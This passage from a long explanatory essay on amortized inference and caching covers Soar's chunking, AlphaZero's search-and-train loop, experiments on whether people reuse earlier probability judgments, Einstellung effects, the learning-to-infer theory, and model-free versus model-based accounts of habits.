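The hardest case is a fitted function that contains a search. Training may select one if search procedures are among the functions available to it and a search fits the data best. Millidge acknowledges this possibility but thought it unlikely within a single pass through the networks of the time, because each pass has a fixed number of steps and can't easily branch. A reader replied that nobody knows what kind of network a search requires. What neural networks actually compute is an empirical question, but the way a system was made doesn't determine how it answers, because a function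 can come from amortized training and still do direct optimization whenever someone uses it.

Millidge expected amortized systems to be safer than direct optimizers because their behaviour should stay close to their training data, while a direct optimizer with enough computing power can do things unlike anything it did before. That inference assumes that the fitted function contains no powerful search. It also assumes that the function behaves sensibly outside its training range, and the straight line shows how badly that assumption can fail.

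### Chunking in Soar

Some systems automatically turn the results of search into stored skill. An early example is Soar, a general problem-solving program that John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed in the 1980s. Soar's knowledge consists of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". When its rules don't determine what to do next, which its designers called an impasse, Soar searches for a solution, for example by simulating each available move. Once it finds one, it saves a new rule, called a chunk, so that the same impasse won't arise again.

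Suppose the goal is to put block B on block C. Block A is on B, and nothing is on C. Soar could move A to the table or move an unrelated block D, and no rule favours either. It simulates moving A and finds that B is then free to go on C. Soar then traces which facts this result depended on, makes them the conditions of the chunk, and replaces the particular blocks with variables. The resulting rule is that if the goal is to put x on y, y is clear, and z is on x, then Soar should move z to the table. The chunk leaves out block D and the blocks' colours because the result didn't depend on them.

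In cache terms, Soar derives the key from a record of its own reasoning. The woman who stored her verdict under "Rosa's" left out the chef. If she had built her key from a record of why she liked the food, it might have included the chef. Because Soar's key contains only what mattered, the chunk applies to blocks that Soar has never seen, unlike an exact table of past situations.

However, the trace can miss conditions that the result depended on. Soar may prefer a move because its search found no objection to it. The absence of an objection is not a fact in memory that Soar can trace, so the chunk may lack that condition and apply even when there is an objection. The key is then too coarse, as with the two-test table for treating a disease.

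Chunks can also slow Soar down. Soar compares its rules with the current situation at every step, and some rules have conditions that can match in a huge number of ways. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom called these "expensive chunks" in 1990. A chunk like this may take more computation to match than the search it replaced.

### The AlphaZero loop

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) notes that in chess, naive search is intractable and brute-force memorization is futile. According to the paper, the strongest engines combine search with a learned estimate of how good each position is. Stockfish 16, one of these engines, learned its estimates from those of an earlier version of Stockfish.

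DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, turns this into a loop. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the final result. The network is the amortized part. Before each move, a search uses the probabilities to select which continuations to explore and the predictions to evaluate positions without playing them out to the end. The search concentrates on moves that turn out well, so the share of the search devoted to each move is usually a better guide than the network's initial probabilities.

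After the game, AlphaZero trains the network on each position. If π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, p(a) is the network's probability for that move, and z is the actual result, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

along with a small penalty that discourages extreme settings in the network. The first term is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the second when its probabilities match the search. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5%, and the search, having found that it wins, devotes 60% of its effort to it. Training raises the network's probability for the sacrifice in that position, and probably in similar ones. The next search starts from the improved guess and can look further, and its results become the next training targets.

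The training targets also become outdated, because they come from searches guided by a weaker version of the network. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for the game of Go, dealt with this by training only on positions from its most recent 500,000 games. Silver and colleagues, who built it, also tested the network without search to measure how much of the system's skill was in the network. The network alone scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, compared with 5,185 with search. With a gap that large, the network alone would almost never win a game against the full system.

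## Experiments on whether people reuse earlier inferences

Suppose a shopkeeper estimates a 60% chance that a delivery will come on Monday, when careful thought would have given 80%. A colleague then asks how likely it is that the delivery will come on Monday and someone will be there to sign for it. If there is a 90% chance that someone will be there, the right answer is 72%. The shopkeeper may well reach that answer by starting from scratch, but will say 54% if they reuse the 60% estimate.

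Researchers can look for reuse by checking whether an error in one answer turns up in a later, related answer. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) predicts more generally that answers to different problems become correlated when they share stored computation. Gershman and Goodman tested this prediction and two others. The later answer should come faster, and both effects should depend on the order of the questions, since people can reuse only what they have already produced.

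The error test works only if people's first answers vary. If everyone answered the first question perfectly, those who reused that answer and those who recomputed it would give the same answer to the second, just as the memoized and plain Fibonacci programs return the same number.

### The officers and the general

Gershman and Goodman showed participants a military hierarchy in which an enemy was trying to bribe the officers. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal. In each of six questions, participants saw what some officers had done, guessed whether another would defect, and rated their confidence on a slider.

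The simple question was about a middle-ranking officer, given what that officer's two subordinates had done. The complex question was about the general, given what the same two subordinates and the general's other direct subordinate had done. Someone who had answered the simple question had already done part of the reasoning for the complex one.

To see what reuse would do, suppose all the observed officers defected. Before seeing any evidence, the middle officer is equally likely to defect or stay loyal. Both subordinates defect with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the middle officer defects, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if not. The probability that the middle officer defects is therefore

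m = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845.

The next step is the probability that the general defects, judging only from those two subordinates:

g = 0.7m + 0.3(1 − m) ≈ 0.638.

The general's other direct subordinate has defected too, which multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. The answer to the complex question is

0.7g / [0.7g + 0.3(1 − g)] ≈ 0.804.

Someone who put m at 0.70 and reused it would get a g of 0.58 and give an answer about the general of roughly 0.763. Their error would shrink from about 14 percentage points in the first answer to about 4 in the second. If people's first answers ranged from 0.5 to 1 and they reasoned perfectly from there, their second answers would range only from 0.70 to 0.845. Slightly careless use of the slider could hide an effect this small.

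Gershman and Goodman recruited 146 people online and split them into two groups of 73. One group answered the simple question third, before the complex one, and the other answered it last. For each person, they put the answer to the simple question into the probability calculation and compared the result with that person's answer to the complex question. The correlation was 0.28 when the simple question came before the complex one. It was −0.11 when the simple question came after, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If order made no difference, a gap this large between the groups would arise about 2% of the time.

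A correlation of 0.28 is weak, accounting for only about 8% of the variation in the complex answers. The way errors shrink, though, gives a reason to expect a weak correlation.

A control question had the same structure as the complex one, but none of the other questions supplied a part of its answer. The researchers put each person's simple answer into the same calculation for this question and found no significant correlation in either group. The control makes it harder to explain the main result by general habits, such as giving too little weight to evidence, because those habits should affect the control question too.

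The order effect is hard to explain with the simplest kind of caching. If people saved intermediate results as a memoized program does, those who began with the complex question would have found the middle officer's probability along the way and could have reused it later. The correlation of −0.11 is no evidence that they did. Gershman and Goodman conjecture that people can answer the complex question in several ways, and are more likely to use the middle officer's probability if they already have it. They say this needs more research.

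### Faster answers

In a second experiment, 134 new participants answered the same questions as quickly as they could by pressing a key. Gershman and Goodman analysed only those who answered "defect", the more likely answer, to the complex question. This left 50 people in the group that got the simple question first and 53 in the other. They compared each person's response time on the complex question with that person's time on the control.

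People who had already answered the simple question were faster on the complex question than on the control. The other group showed no clear difference. The advantage was significantly larger in the group that answered the simple question first, as expected if people reuse earlier inferences.

However, the paper labels the complex question in two ways. Under one labelling, it came fifth for both groups, after the control. Under the other, it came sixth for the simple-first group and third for the other group, so only the simple-first group had practised on the control before reaching it. In that case, extra practice could explain some or all of the difference in speed. The correlations are better evidence for reuse because practice alone would not make a person's error in one answer reappear in another.

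### Objects in a photograph

The officer experiment relied on whatever mistakes people happened to make. In *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2018), Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues instead used the wording of a question to push people's first answers up or down. They had already reported two of the 2018 paper's three experiments in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (2017), and Dasgupta describes all three in detail in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2019).

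Participants imagined that a friend was looking at a photo and had mentioned one object in it, such as a table. They had 20 seconds to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the photo also showed an object starting with C. One version of the question included typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain, or any other object starting with C"), another included atypical ones (such as a cannon, a cow and a canoe), and a third included none. The probability is the same in all three versions, because "any other object" covers whatever the examples leave out.

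People gave higher estimates after typical examples and lower ones after atypical examples. Dasgupta explains this by supposing that people imagine a small sample of objects, starting from the examples, and base their estimate on how many begin with C. A newly imagined object is more likely to replace the previous one if it is more probable in the scene. Chairs are common near tables, so someone who starts from a chair tends to stay with it. Someone who starts from a canoe soon moves on to something more likely, such as a toothbrush, which doesn't begin with C.

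The second question always used the plain wording and added a letter, as in "an object starting with C or R". Any effect of the examples on this answer must therefore have come from the first question. The first experiment had 84 participants, and Dasgupta and her co-authors analysed the answers of 78.

| Wording of the first question | Mean first answer | Mean second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | 59.4 | 58.5 |
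| No examples | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Atypical examples | 31.4 | 46.4 |

Atypical examples in the first question lowered the second answer by about 10 points. Typical examples raised it by 1.6 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance in this simple comparison. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between objects showed an effect in both directions. Typical examples raised the first answer by 12.6 points and the second by 4.4, while atypical examples lowered them by 15.7 and 7.9.

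The errors in people's first and second answers were also correlated (0.67). This is weaker evidence of reuse than the differences between wordings, since people who set the slider high for every question would also produce a correlation. The researchers chose the wording at random, so slider habits cannot easily explain the wording's effect on the second answer.

If people had saved their first number and added an estimate for R, the whole error should have carried over. Only about a third of it did after typical examples, and about half after atypical ones. The averages don't show whether people reused their first answer on some occasions and started again on others, or mixed it with new thinking each time.

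### Summaries or samples

People might have kept the objects they imagined for the first question and pooled them with new ones. Or they might have kept a cached conclusion instead, a summary such as "60 for C", and combined it with a new estimate for R.

Distraction should have different effects depending on whether people pool the objects they imagined for both questions or carry over a stored summary from the first. Suppose the first question leaves someone with 100 imagined objects that make their estimate 10 points too high. If the second question produces 100 unbiased objects, pooling all 200 makes the second answer 5 points too high. If distraction during the second question cuts the new objects to 50, the error rises to 6.7 points. With a stored summary, distraction during the second question would leave the carried-over error unchanged. Distraction during the first question would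 increase it, because people would have less time to move away from the starting examples and would save a more biased number. In Dasgupta's simulations of pooling, distraction during the first question generally reduced the carried-over error, because there were fewer biased objects to carry forward.

In the second experiment, 80 people had to remember three digits while they answered either the first or the second question. The carry-over was larger when they did this during the first question. For pairs of questions that shared a letter, the standardized effect size (a difference divided by a measure of how much the results vary) was 0.8, compared with 0.56 when they remembered the digits during the second question. Dasgupta and colleagues took this as evidence that people store summaries.

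The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for carry-over itself. In a statistical model of the second answers, atypical examples lowered those answers by 6.9 points when people remembered digits during the first question and by 3.2 when they did so during the second. The smaller figure was not distinguishable from zero. But each figure has a standard error of about 2.2, so if we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference of 3.7 has a standard error of roughly 3.1 and could easily have arisen by chance. For typical examples the two figures were almost the same, at 5.8 and 5.3.

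Dasgupta treats storing every sample and storing a single number as simplified extremes, and suggests that people do something in between.

### Anchoring

Considering a number can move someone's next estimate closer to it, even when the number is irrelevant, an effect called anchoring. Someone who answers 60 to the first question might therefore give a second answer closer to 60 without reusing any of the reasoning behind the first.

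The digit experiment tested this by including second questions that shared no letter with the first, which made up half of the total. After a question about C, for example, participants might estimate the chance of "T or R" instead of "C or R". Anchoring on the earlier number should affect both kinds of question equally. The correlation between the first and second errors was 0.41 when the questions shared a letter and 0.15 when they did not.

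Anchoring may still account for part of the carry-over. When there was no shared letter and people had to remember digits during the first question, the effect size was 0.42, although neither kind of example alone produced a statistically clear effect. But anchoring doesn't explain why a shared letter made the carry-over stronger.

The officer experiment gives another reason to doubt that anchoring is the whole explanation. In the simple-first group, the control question came immediately after the simple one. An anchor should have affected the next answer, but the researchers found no significant correlation between the two answers.

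On trials where participants had to remember digits while answering the second question, they also recalled the digits better when that question shared a letter with the first. Reuse would leave them more attention for the digits. Anchoring on a number does not obviously explain this improvement.

### When the situation changes

The third experiment had 100 participants, 93 of whom were included in the analysis. The letter now stayed the same between the two questions, but the object in the photo changed. For example, a participant might estimate the chance that a photo with a rug also contains an object beginning with B, then answer the same question about a photo with a curtain or one with a car.

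The researchers chose the new objects by comparing which things tend to appear alongside each one. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It was 0.08 for the rug and the curtain and 8.66 for the rug and the car, so reusing the first answer would make sense for the curtain but not for the car.

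Typical examples in the first question raised the second answer by 5.2 points overall. The rise was statistically significant for similar objects but not for dissimilar ones, though the difference between those two cases was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The overall effect sizes were small, at 0.17 and 0.11. Atypical examples produced no clear carry-over.

The experiment tests what people use as the key when they cache an answer. If they stored answers under the letter alone, "B" would give a hit for the rug, the curtain and the car, while a key that included the exact object would give a miss for both new photos. The results hint at something in between, like the fuzzy table of square roots that accepts nearby numbers. They do not explain how people could judge the similarity. Dasgupta notes that calculating the divergence exactly would require the probabilities that people are trying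 to estimate.

### Practice and instance theory

Other evidence comes from practice on problems that repeat exactly. In his 1988 instance theory of how skills become automatic, the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed that people store a separate memory each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, they retrieve these memories and calculate the answer afresh in parallel, and they use whichever answer comes first.

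Some invented figures show why practice would help quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose retrieving any one memory takes between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, with every time in that range equally likely. The fastest of n memories then takes, on average,

0.5 + 2/(n + 1) seconds.

This is 1.5 seconds with one memory, 0.7 with nine and 0.6 with nineteen. The first few repetitions bring most of the improvement.

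Psychologists have tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether statements such as "A + 2 = C" are true. Beginners count through the letters, so adding five takes longer than adding two. After much practice on the same problems, the difference nearly disappears, but people remain slow on letters they have not practised.

People who had only learned to count faster would still take longer for five steps than for two, and would also be faster with new letters, whereas neither would be expected if they were retrieving answers from memory.

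Memory in Logan's theory differs from an ordinary computer cache in two ways. The learner keeps many memories of the same problem, while a cache usually keeps one entry per key. The learner also starts retrieval and calculation together, whereas a program typically checks the cache before it computes. People would therefore gradually change from calculating to remembering, without separately deciding whether to trust their memories.

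Experiments on alphabet arithmetic show that people retrieve answers to familiar questions, while the officer and photo experiments test whether they use old answers to build new ones. *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) reviews the wider evidence on how people reuse past computation, including in mental arithmetic and planning.

### Priming and the wish to be consistent

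Priming is a more serious rival explanation than anchoring for the results of the photo experiments. Reading about a chair, a computer and a curtain may make those objects easier to imagine a minute later. When people then answer the second question, about "C or R", the same objects would come to mind again and raise the estimate. This would carry an error forward even if people had not stored a conclusion.

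The questions with no shared letter do not rule out priming, because a chair is no use as an example of something beginning with T or R. Priming could also explain why participants remembered the digits better when the letters overlapped, since familiar examples may take less effort to find. The distraction results could in principle count against it. If primed examples gave people a starting point for the second question, those examples should have more influence when people are distracted during that question. The carry-over was instead larger when people were distracted during the first question, but that difference is too uncertain to settle the matter.

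Priming explains the results of the officer experiment less well, because the simple question gave participants no list of examples to remember, and the experiment tested whether each person's own numerical error affected a later answer. Together, the experiments make some form of reuse likely, but only the officer experiment gives fairly direct evidence that people reuse a conclusion instead of the material behind it.

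People might also reason again and then adjust the result to fit their earlier answer. Someone who has just put the chance of a C object at 60 would look confused if they then put the chance of a C or R object at 50. Participants answered online, and the photo experimenters did not tell them that the questions came in related pairs, so they had little reason to worry about looking confused, but they may still have wanted their answers to be consistent.

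People may agree with their earlier judgments for reasons other than vanity. Dasgupta describes studies in which people decided whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right of a reference direction, and this decision then influenced their estimate of the exact direction. If someone's memory of the dots is unreliable, their earlier decision may be useful evidence about what they saw. They would then be using a stored conclusion as one input to new reasoning.

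Response times could help separate these explanations. Someone who reasons from scratch and then adjusts the answer should take at least as long as someone who only reasons from scratch, while someone who reuses an answer should be faster. The officer response times fit reuse, though practice might also explain them. Another test would compare people who report their first answer with people who work it out but never state it. A wish to look consistent should mainly affect those who stated an answer.

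### Later evidence

The second and third photo experiments found carry-over again with new participants, though in the third it was no longer clear after atypical examples. Gershman and Goodman co-wrote both the officer study and the photo study, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) later cited the photo results among its evidence that people learn how to make inferences through the problems they meet, which could also produce lasting biases in judgment.

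*Memory reactivation during rest forms shortcuts in a cognitive map* tested whether prompting people's memories during a break would help them connect things they had learned separately. After the break, participants heard sounds and had to infer which outcome went with each one. The group whose memories the researchers had reactivated chose more accurately (p = 0.013, one-tailed). This could mean that the brain works out some links in advance during rest. However, a ready-made answer should also be quick to retrieve, and this group did not respond significantly faster.

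Other recent work suggests that people can reason from scratch when a situation is new. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) tested a computer system that builds a new probabilistic model from a description in ordinary language. Across three experiments, the system's answers correlated well with people's judgments. By one measure, the spread of its answers matched the participants' about as closely as the participants matched one another.

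A model with no memory can match a group's judgments even if its members reuse their answers, so such a match doesn't count against reuse. In the officer experiment, participants' average answers correlated at 0.92 with the correct probabilities. The carry-over appeared only when Gershman and Goodman compared each person's later answer with that person's earlier one and took account of which question came first.

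## Heuristics and habits as stored results

A heuristic is a quick method that usually gives a good enough answer. Psychologists use the word both for procedures that people run afresh each time and for solutions they have stored, though only the stored solutions count as caching.

### A cheap procedure

In 1996 Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described a procedure called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say whether Bremen or Heidelberg has more inhabitants. They think of facts that tend to go with large cities, starting with the most reliable, and stop at the first one that is true of only one of the two. Neither city is the national capital, so that fact doesn't help. Bremen has a football team in Germany's top league and Heidelberg doesn't, so they answer "Bremen" and ignore everything else they know.

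This person may never have compared the two cities. They would change their answer if they learned that Heidelberg had gained a top team and Bremen had lost its own, while someone who had memorized "Bremen is larger than Heidelberg" would not.

Take-the-best does depend on one stored result, the order in which people check the facts. They must have learned that being the capital is a better sign of a city's size than having a football team. That ranking can become outdated, even though people make each comparison anew.

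### Water jars

Abraham Luchins (1942) showed how a stored solution can go wrong. He asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In one problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C), which leaves 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 units.

Luchins gave people several problems that this method solved, followed by problems with a much shorter solution.

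| A, B, C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

Most people who had practised the long method kept using it for the problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units. People who had not practised it nearly always saw that they could fill jar A and pour off enough to fill jar C. Luchins called this effect *Einstellung*, German for a mental set.

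People had stored a method rather than a number, so they still had to do new arithmetic each time. The key for retrieving the method was too coarse. It seems to have been something like "three jars, with the big one in the middle", which also fits problems with an easier solution.

Some participants may have reasonably assumed that similar problems called for the same method. That could explain why they used it when it worked, but it is a weaker explanation for their failures with 28, 76, 3. There the long method gives 42, which is plainly wrong, yet many practised people failed to find A − C. A program that rejects a cached answer can compute a new one as well as it could before, but in Luchins's participants the stored method interfered with the search for an alternative.

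### Chess players

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) found the same effect in experienced chess players. They showed the players a position with two ways to win. One was a famous five-move sequence ending in a "smothered mate", in which a knight attacks a king trapped by its own pieces. The other took three moves but was less familiar. Many strong players found the familiar win and missed the shorter one. When the researchers changed the position so that the smothered mate no longer worked, comparable players found the three-move win.

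The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The best players were affected least, so greater expertise didn't simply make people more rigid.

The researchers also tracked players' eye movements. After finding the familiar win, players said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. This suggests that a stored solution can block the search for a better one by directing people's attention to the features that brought it to mind, even when they sincerely try to think again. People may therefore be wrong when they report that they have reconsidered a conclusion.

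### Learning to infer

People can also carry over habits of reasoning from typical questions to untypical ones. In a well-known problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time testifies that the cab in an accident was Green. The odds that it was Green are

(15/85) × (80/20) = 12/17,

which is a probability of about 41%. People often give a much higher answer because they give too little weight to the 15%, an error called base-rate neglect.

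In other experiments, people give too little weight to the evidence. Suppose one bag contains 70% red chips and another 30%, and someone draws eight red chips and four blue ones from a bag chosen at random. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is about 97%, but people typically give a lower figure.

A formula with two adjustable weights covers both errors:

log(final odds) = a × log(odds before the evidence) + b × log(strength of the evidence).

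Correct reasoning has a = b = 1. In the cab problem, someone with b = 1 would answer 63% if a = 0.5 and 80% if a = 0.

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people learn these weights from the questions they usually encounter. It models the learner as a small neural network that takes in the base rate and the evidence and returns a probability. Training brings the network's answers as close as possible to the correct ones, on average over the training questions, without anyone supplying the correct answers.

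The network has only two units in its middle layer, so it can't be accurate on every question. Common questions count most in the average, so training makes the network accurate on those and less accurate on rare ones. The network doesn't store answers to particular questions, so this is amortized inference rather than a cache in the strict sense.

### Which biases the model reproduces

Dasgupta and her co-authors trained the network on questions from 15 published experiments. Like the human participants, it gave the evidence too little weight, especially when samples were larger or the evidence was more informative. It also underweighted base rates. These errors mostly disappeared when the network had eight units instead of two, so in the model they come from limited capacity.

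The network's answers also depended on the mix of training questions. When the evidence was uninformative in 90% of them, the network gave answers between roughly 27% and 73%, even when the correct answer was close to certainty.

In another study, people judged which way a coin was biased from a series of spins. They gave a weight of 0.81 to the proportion of heads and 0.31 to the number of spins, though both weights should have been 1. The network also gave more weight to the proportion of heads (0.67) than to the number of spins (0.48), but the difference was smaller than people's.

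The researchers also ran a new experiment in which 201 people guessed which of two urns a ball came from. A wheel of fortune showed how likely each urn was before the draw, and the coloured balls in the urns supplied the evidence. For the first 80 trials, one group saw informative wheels and nearly uninformative urns, and the other saw the reverse. Both groups then answered the same kinds of test questions.

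| Earlier questions | People: base rate | People: evidence | Network: base rate | Network: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative base rates | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Informative evidence | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

As the theory predicts, each group gave more weight to the kind of information that had been useful earlier. But the network's base-rate weight differed by 0.51 between the two kinds of training, compared with only 0.10 for people. Dasgupta describes the model's main predictions as qualitative, and the experiment supports their direction. The small change in people suggests that they also have a more general ability to combine base rates with evidence, which 80 trials did little to alter.

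The cab problem shows how the design of an experiment can create a bias. A participant who sees only one base rate has no chance to learn that base rates matter. Under this condition, the network ignored the base rate completely. It paid some attention when the same learner saw both 15% and 85%, and people also use base rates more when they see more than one. The complete neglect depends on assuming that participants have never met any other question, which Dasgupta acknowledges is extreme.

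The network also did better when the correct probabilities resembled those in its training. Its answers then correlated with the correct ones at 0.78, compared with only 0.14 otherwise. Similarly, a study found that people reasoned more accurately about medical and other everyday cases when the figures were believable.

The theory may also explain why people in the photo experiments seemed to reuse answers more for similar objects, even though they had no obvious way to calculate similarity. In a simplified simulation, Dasgupta trained a network on a biased answer for one object. The network's answers then changed more for similar objects than for dissimilar ones, without a separate calculation of similarity, because it uses the same settings for all objects.

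*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* (2026) also explains both errors as different weightings of prior beliefs and evidence by a reasoner with limited resources. This account overlaps a good deal with the learning-to-infer theory, whose distinctive claim is that the weights come from the mix of past questions. The urn experiment is the most direct test of that claim.

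### Storing how good an action is

People and animals might also store the values of actions. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, a model-free learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. Suppose it takes the action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. It then updates the number:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

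Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value among the actions available in the new situation. The learning rate α controls the size of the update, and γ reduces the value of later rewards.

Suppose a rat has a stored value of 5 for pressing a lever. Pressing it brings no immediate reward but opens a food tray, and the rat has a stored value of 8 for going to the tray. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracketed term is 0 + 7.2 − 5 = 2.2, so the value of pressing rises to 5.22. Next time, the rat can use this number without thinking about the tray or the food. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) describes the model-free system as using "values cached from the outcome history" of actions.

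A model-based learner works out the consequences when it has to choose:

value of a = Σ (probability of each outcome after a) × (what that outcome is worth now).

Suppose a rat gets a pellet half the time it presses a lever. If a pellet is worth 10, pressing is worth 5. Then suppose the pellets make the rat ill, so that a pellet is worth −4. A rat that plans will value pressing at −2 and stop at once. A rat that relies on its stored value will still have the outdated value of roughly 5, because nothing has happened at the lever to change it.

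### The devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson turned this difference into an experiment. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Rats learn to press a lever for food. Back in their home cages, they either eat their fill of that food or receive an injection that makes them feel sick after eating it. The researchers then return them to the lever and count the presses, delivering no food so that the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

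After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food. After extensive training, they keep pressing. Psychologists call the persistent pressing a habit.

To explain why a rat switches to stored values after more practice, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain estimates an action's value both by planning and from stored values, tracks how uncertain each estimate is, and acts on the more certain one. Planning is more reliable at first because it makes better use of limited experience. But the animal can't follow every possible consequence, so planning also introduces errors that practice doesn't remove. Stored values start out unreliable and improve steadily with practice.

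An example with invented figures illustrates how control could shift from the plan to the stored value. Suppose that after n training sessions, the uncertainty is 40/n for the stored value and 10/n + 2 for the plan. After five sessions, the stored value has an uncertainty of 8 and the plan 4. The two are equal after 15 sessions. After 40, the stored value is at 1 and the plan at 2.25, so the rat relies on the stored value.

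The proposal also fits evidence that rats stay sensitive to devaluation longer when two actions lead to two different foods. These rats have less experience with each action, so their stored values remain uncertain.

The brain estimates q, the chance in the earlier model that a stored answer is wrong, from past experience with the action. When a rat becomes ill in its home cage, the stored value of pressing the lever is suddenly wrong, but the rat's experience at the lever gives no sign of this. The rule therefore still picks the stored value.

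### The two-step task

Researchers who study people often use a game with two choices per round. The first choice, between two options, leads to one of two screens, where the player makes a second choice that may win a reward. *Active inference and the two-step task* describes the original design, in which each first-choice option leads to its usual screen with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. The chances of winning drift during the game, so players have to keep learning.

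Rounds with an unusual transition distinguish model-free learners from planners. Suppose left usually leads to green and right to yellow. A player chooses left, lands on yellow by chance, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits the win to choosing left and becomes more likely to choose left again. A planner becomes more likely to choose right, because yellow now looks better and right usually leads there.

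If each screen starts with a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, the win raises yellow's value to 0.6. The planner then computes a value of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 for left and 0.57 for right. The model-free learner raises its stored value for left from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves right at 0.5.

In 2011 Daw and colleagues reported that people's choices showed a mix of both patterns. But the original game gave people little reason to plan. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, later researchers documented this problem, and a newer version of the game rewards planning more.

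### Storing predictions instead of values

An agent can also store part of the calculation. Dayan proposed in 1993 that it could save which situations usually follow from where it is now, without saving how good they are. This is the successor representation. If M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent expects to visit s′ after s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the current reward at s′, then

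value of s = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′).

Suppose the left door in a building leads to a café and the right door to a reading room. Both are one step away, and the agent discounts value by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the café is worth 10 and the reading room 6, the left door is worth 9 and the right door 5.4. If the café then starts serving terrible coffee and its value falls to 2, the left door's value falls to 1.8, and the agent switches to the right door without relearning anything.

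But if builders swap the two corridors, the stored predictions are out of date. The agent will go left and end up in the reading room, even if it has seen where the new corridors lead. Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested people on both kinds of change and found that they adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, whereas full planning should handle both equally well. Still, people partly adjusted to changed routes, so they seem to combine stored predictions with some planning.

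This limits what the devaluation test can show. An animal that stops pressing for a devalued food may be planning, or it may be combining stored predictions with a fresh judgment of the food.

### Five failures to produce habits

If practice shifts control to stored values, long training should make people less sensitive to devaluation. Before 2018, only one published experiment had found this in humans. Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, and those who trained for three days kept pressing for a snack even after eating their fill of it. De Wit and colleagues reported five attempts to get a similar result.

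| Task | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
| Avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| Win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
| Earn snacks, New York | 64 | 1 day | 3 days |
| Earn snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day | 3 days |

More training did not produce stronger habits in any of these experiments. In the shock experiment, after the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, people cut their responses to that side's warning signal by 74%, compared with 2% for the side still connected. The amount of training made no clear difference. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials differed somewhat from the group with four, but the group with 96 did not. In the coin experiment and the New York snack experiment, the data were about four times as likely if training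 made no difference to people's sensitivity to devaluation as if it did.

These failures don't show that people lack habits. Even three days is short compared with years of taking the same route to work. Removing an electrode is also a very obvious change, and de Wit and colleagues suggest that a more gradual one might prompt less deliberate planning. But the change in the snack experiments was gradual, and they still showed no effect.

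Other researchers have since had more success inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, published in 2023, used a phone game and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. People who engaged more with the game were more likely to stay flexible, even though they had more practice and more rewards. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with flexible behaviour rather than habits, which is the opposite of what we would expect if habits are stored model-free values.

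In 2025, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reported a method that produced inflexible responses in a single session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another. They had not yet tested whether the results predict people's habits in daily life.

### Habits without values

Even a clear failure of the devaluation test doesn't show whether someone has stored an outdated value for the action or just a tendency to repeat it. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) traces the second idea to Edward Thorndike's "law of exercise", under which repetition alone strengthens a habit. Under his "law of effect", the outcome also matters.

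Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model on the older idea. It keeps a habit strength H for each action in each situation. After every choice, the strength of the chosen action moves towards 1 and the others move towards 0:

new H = H + α(1 − H) for the chosen action, and new H = H − αH for the others.

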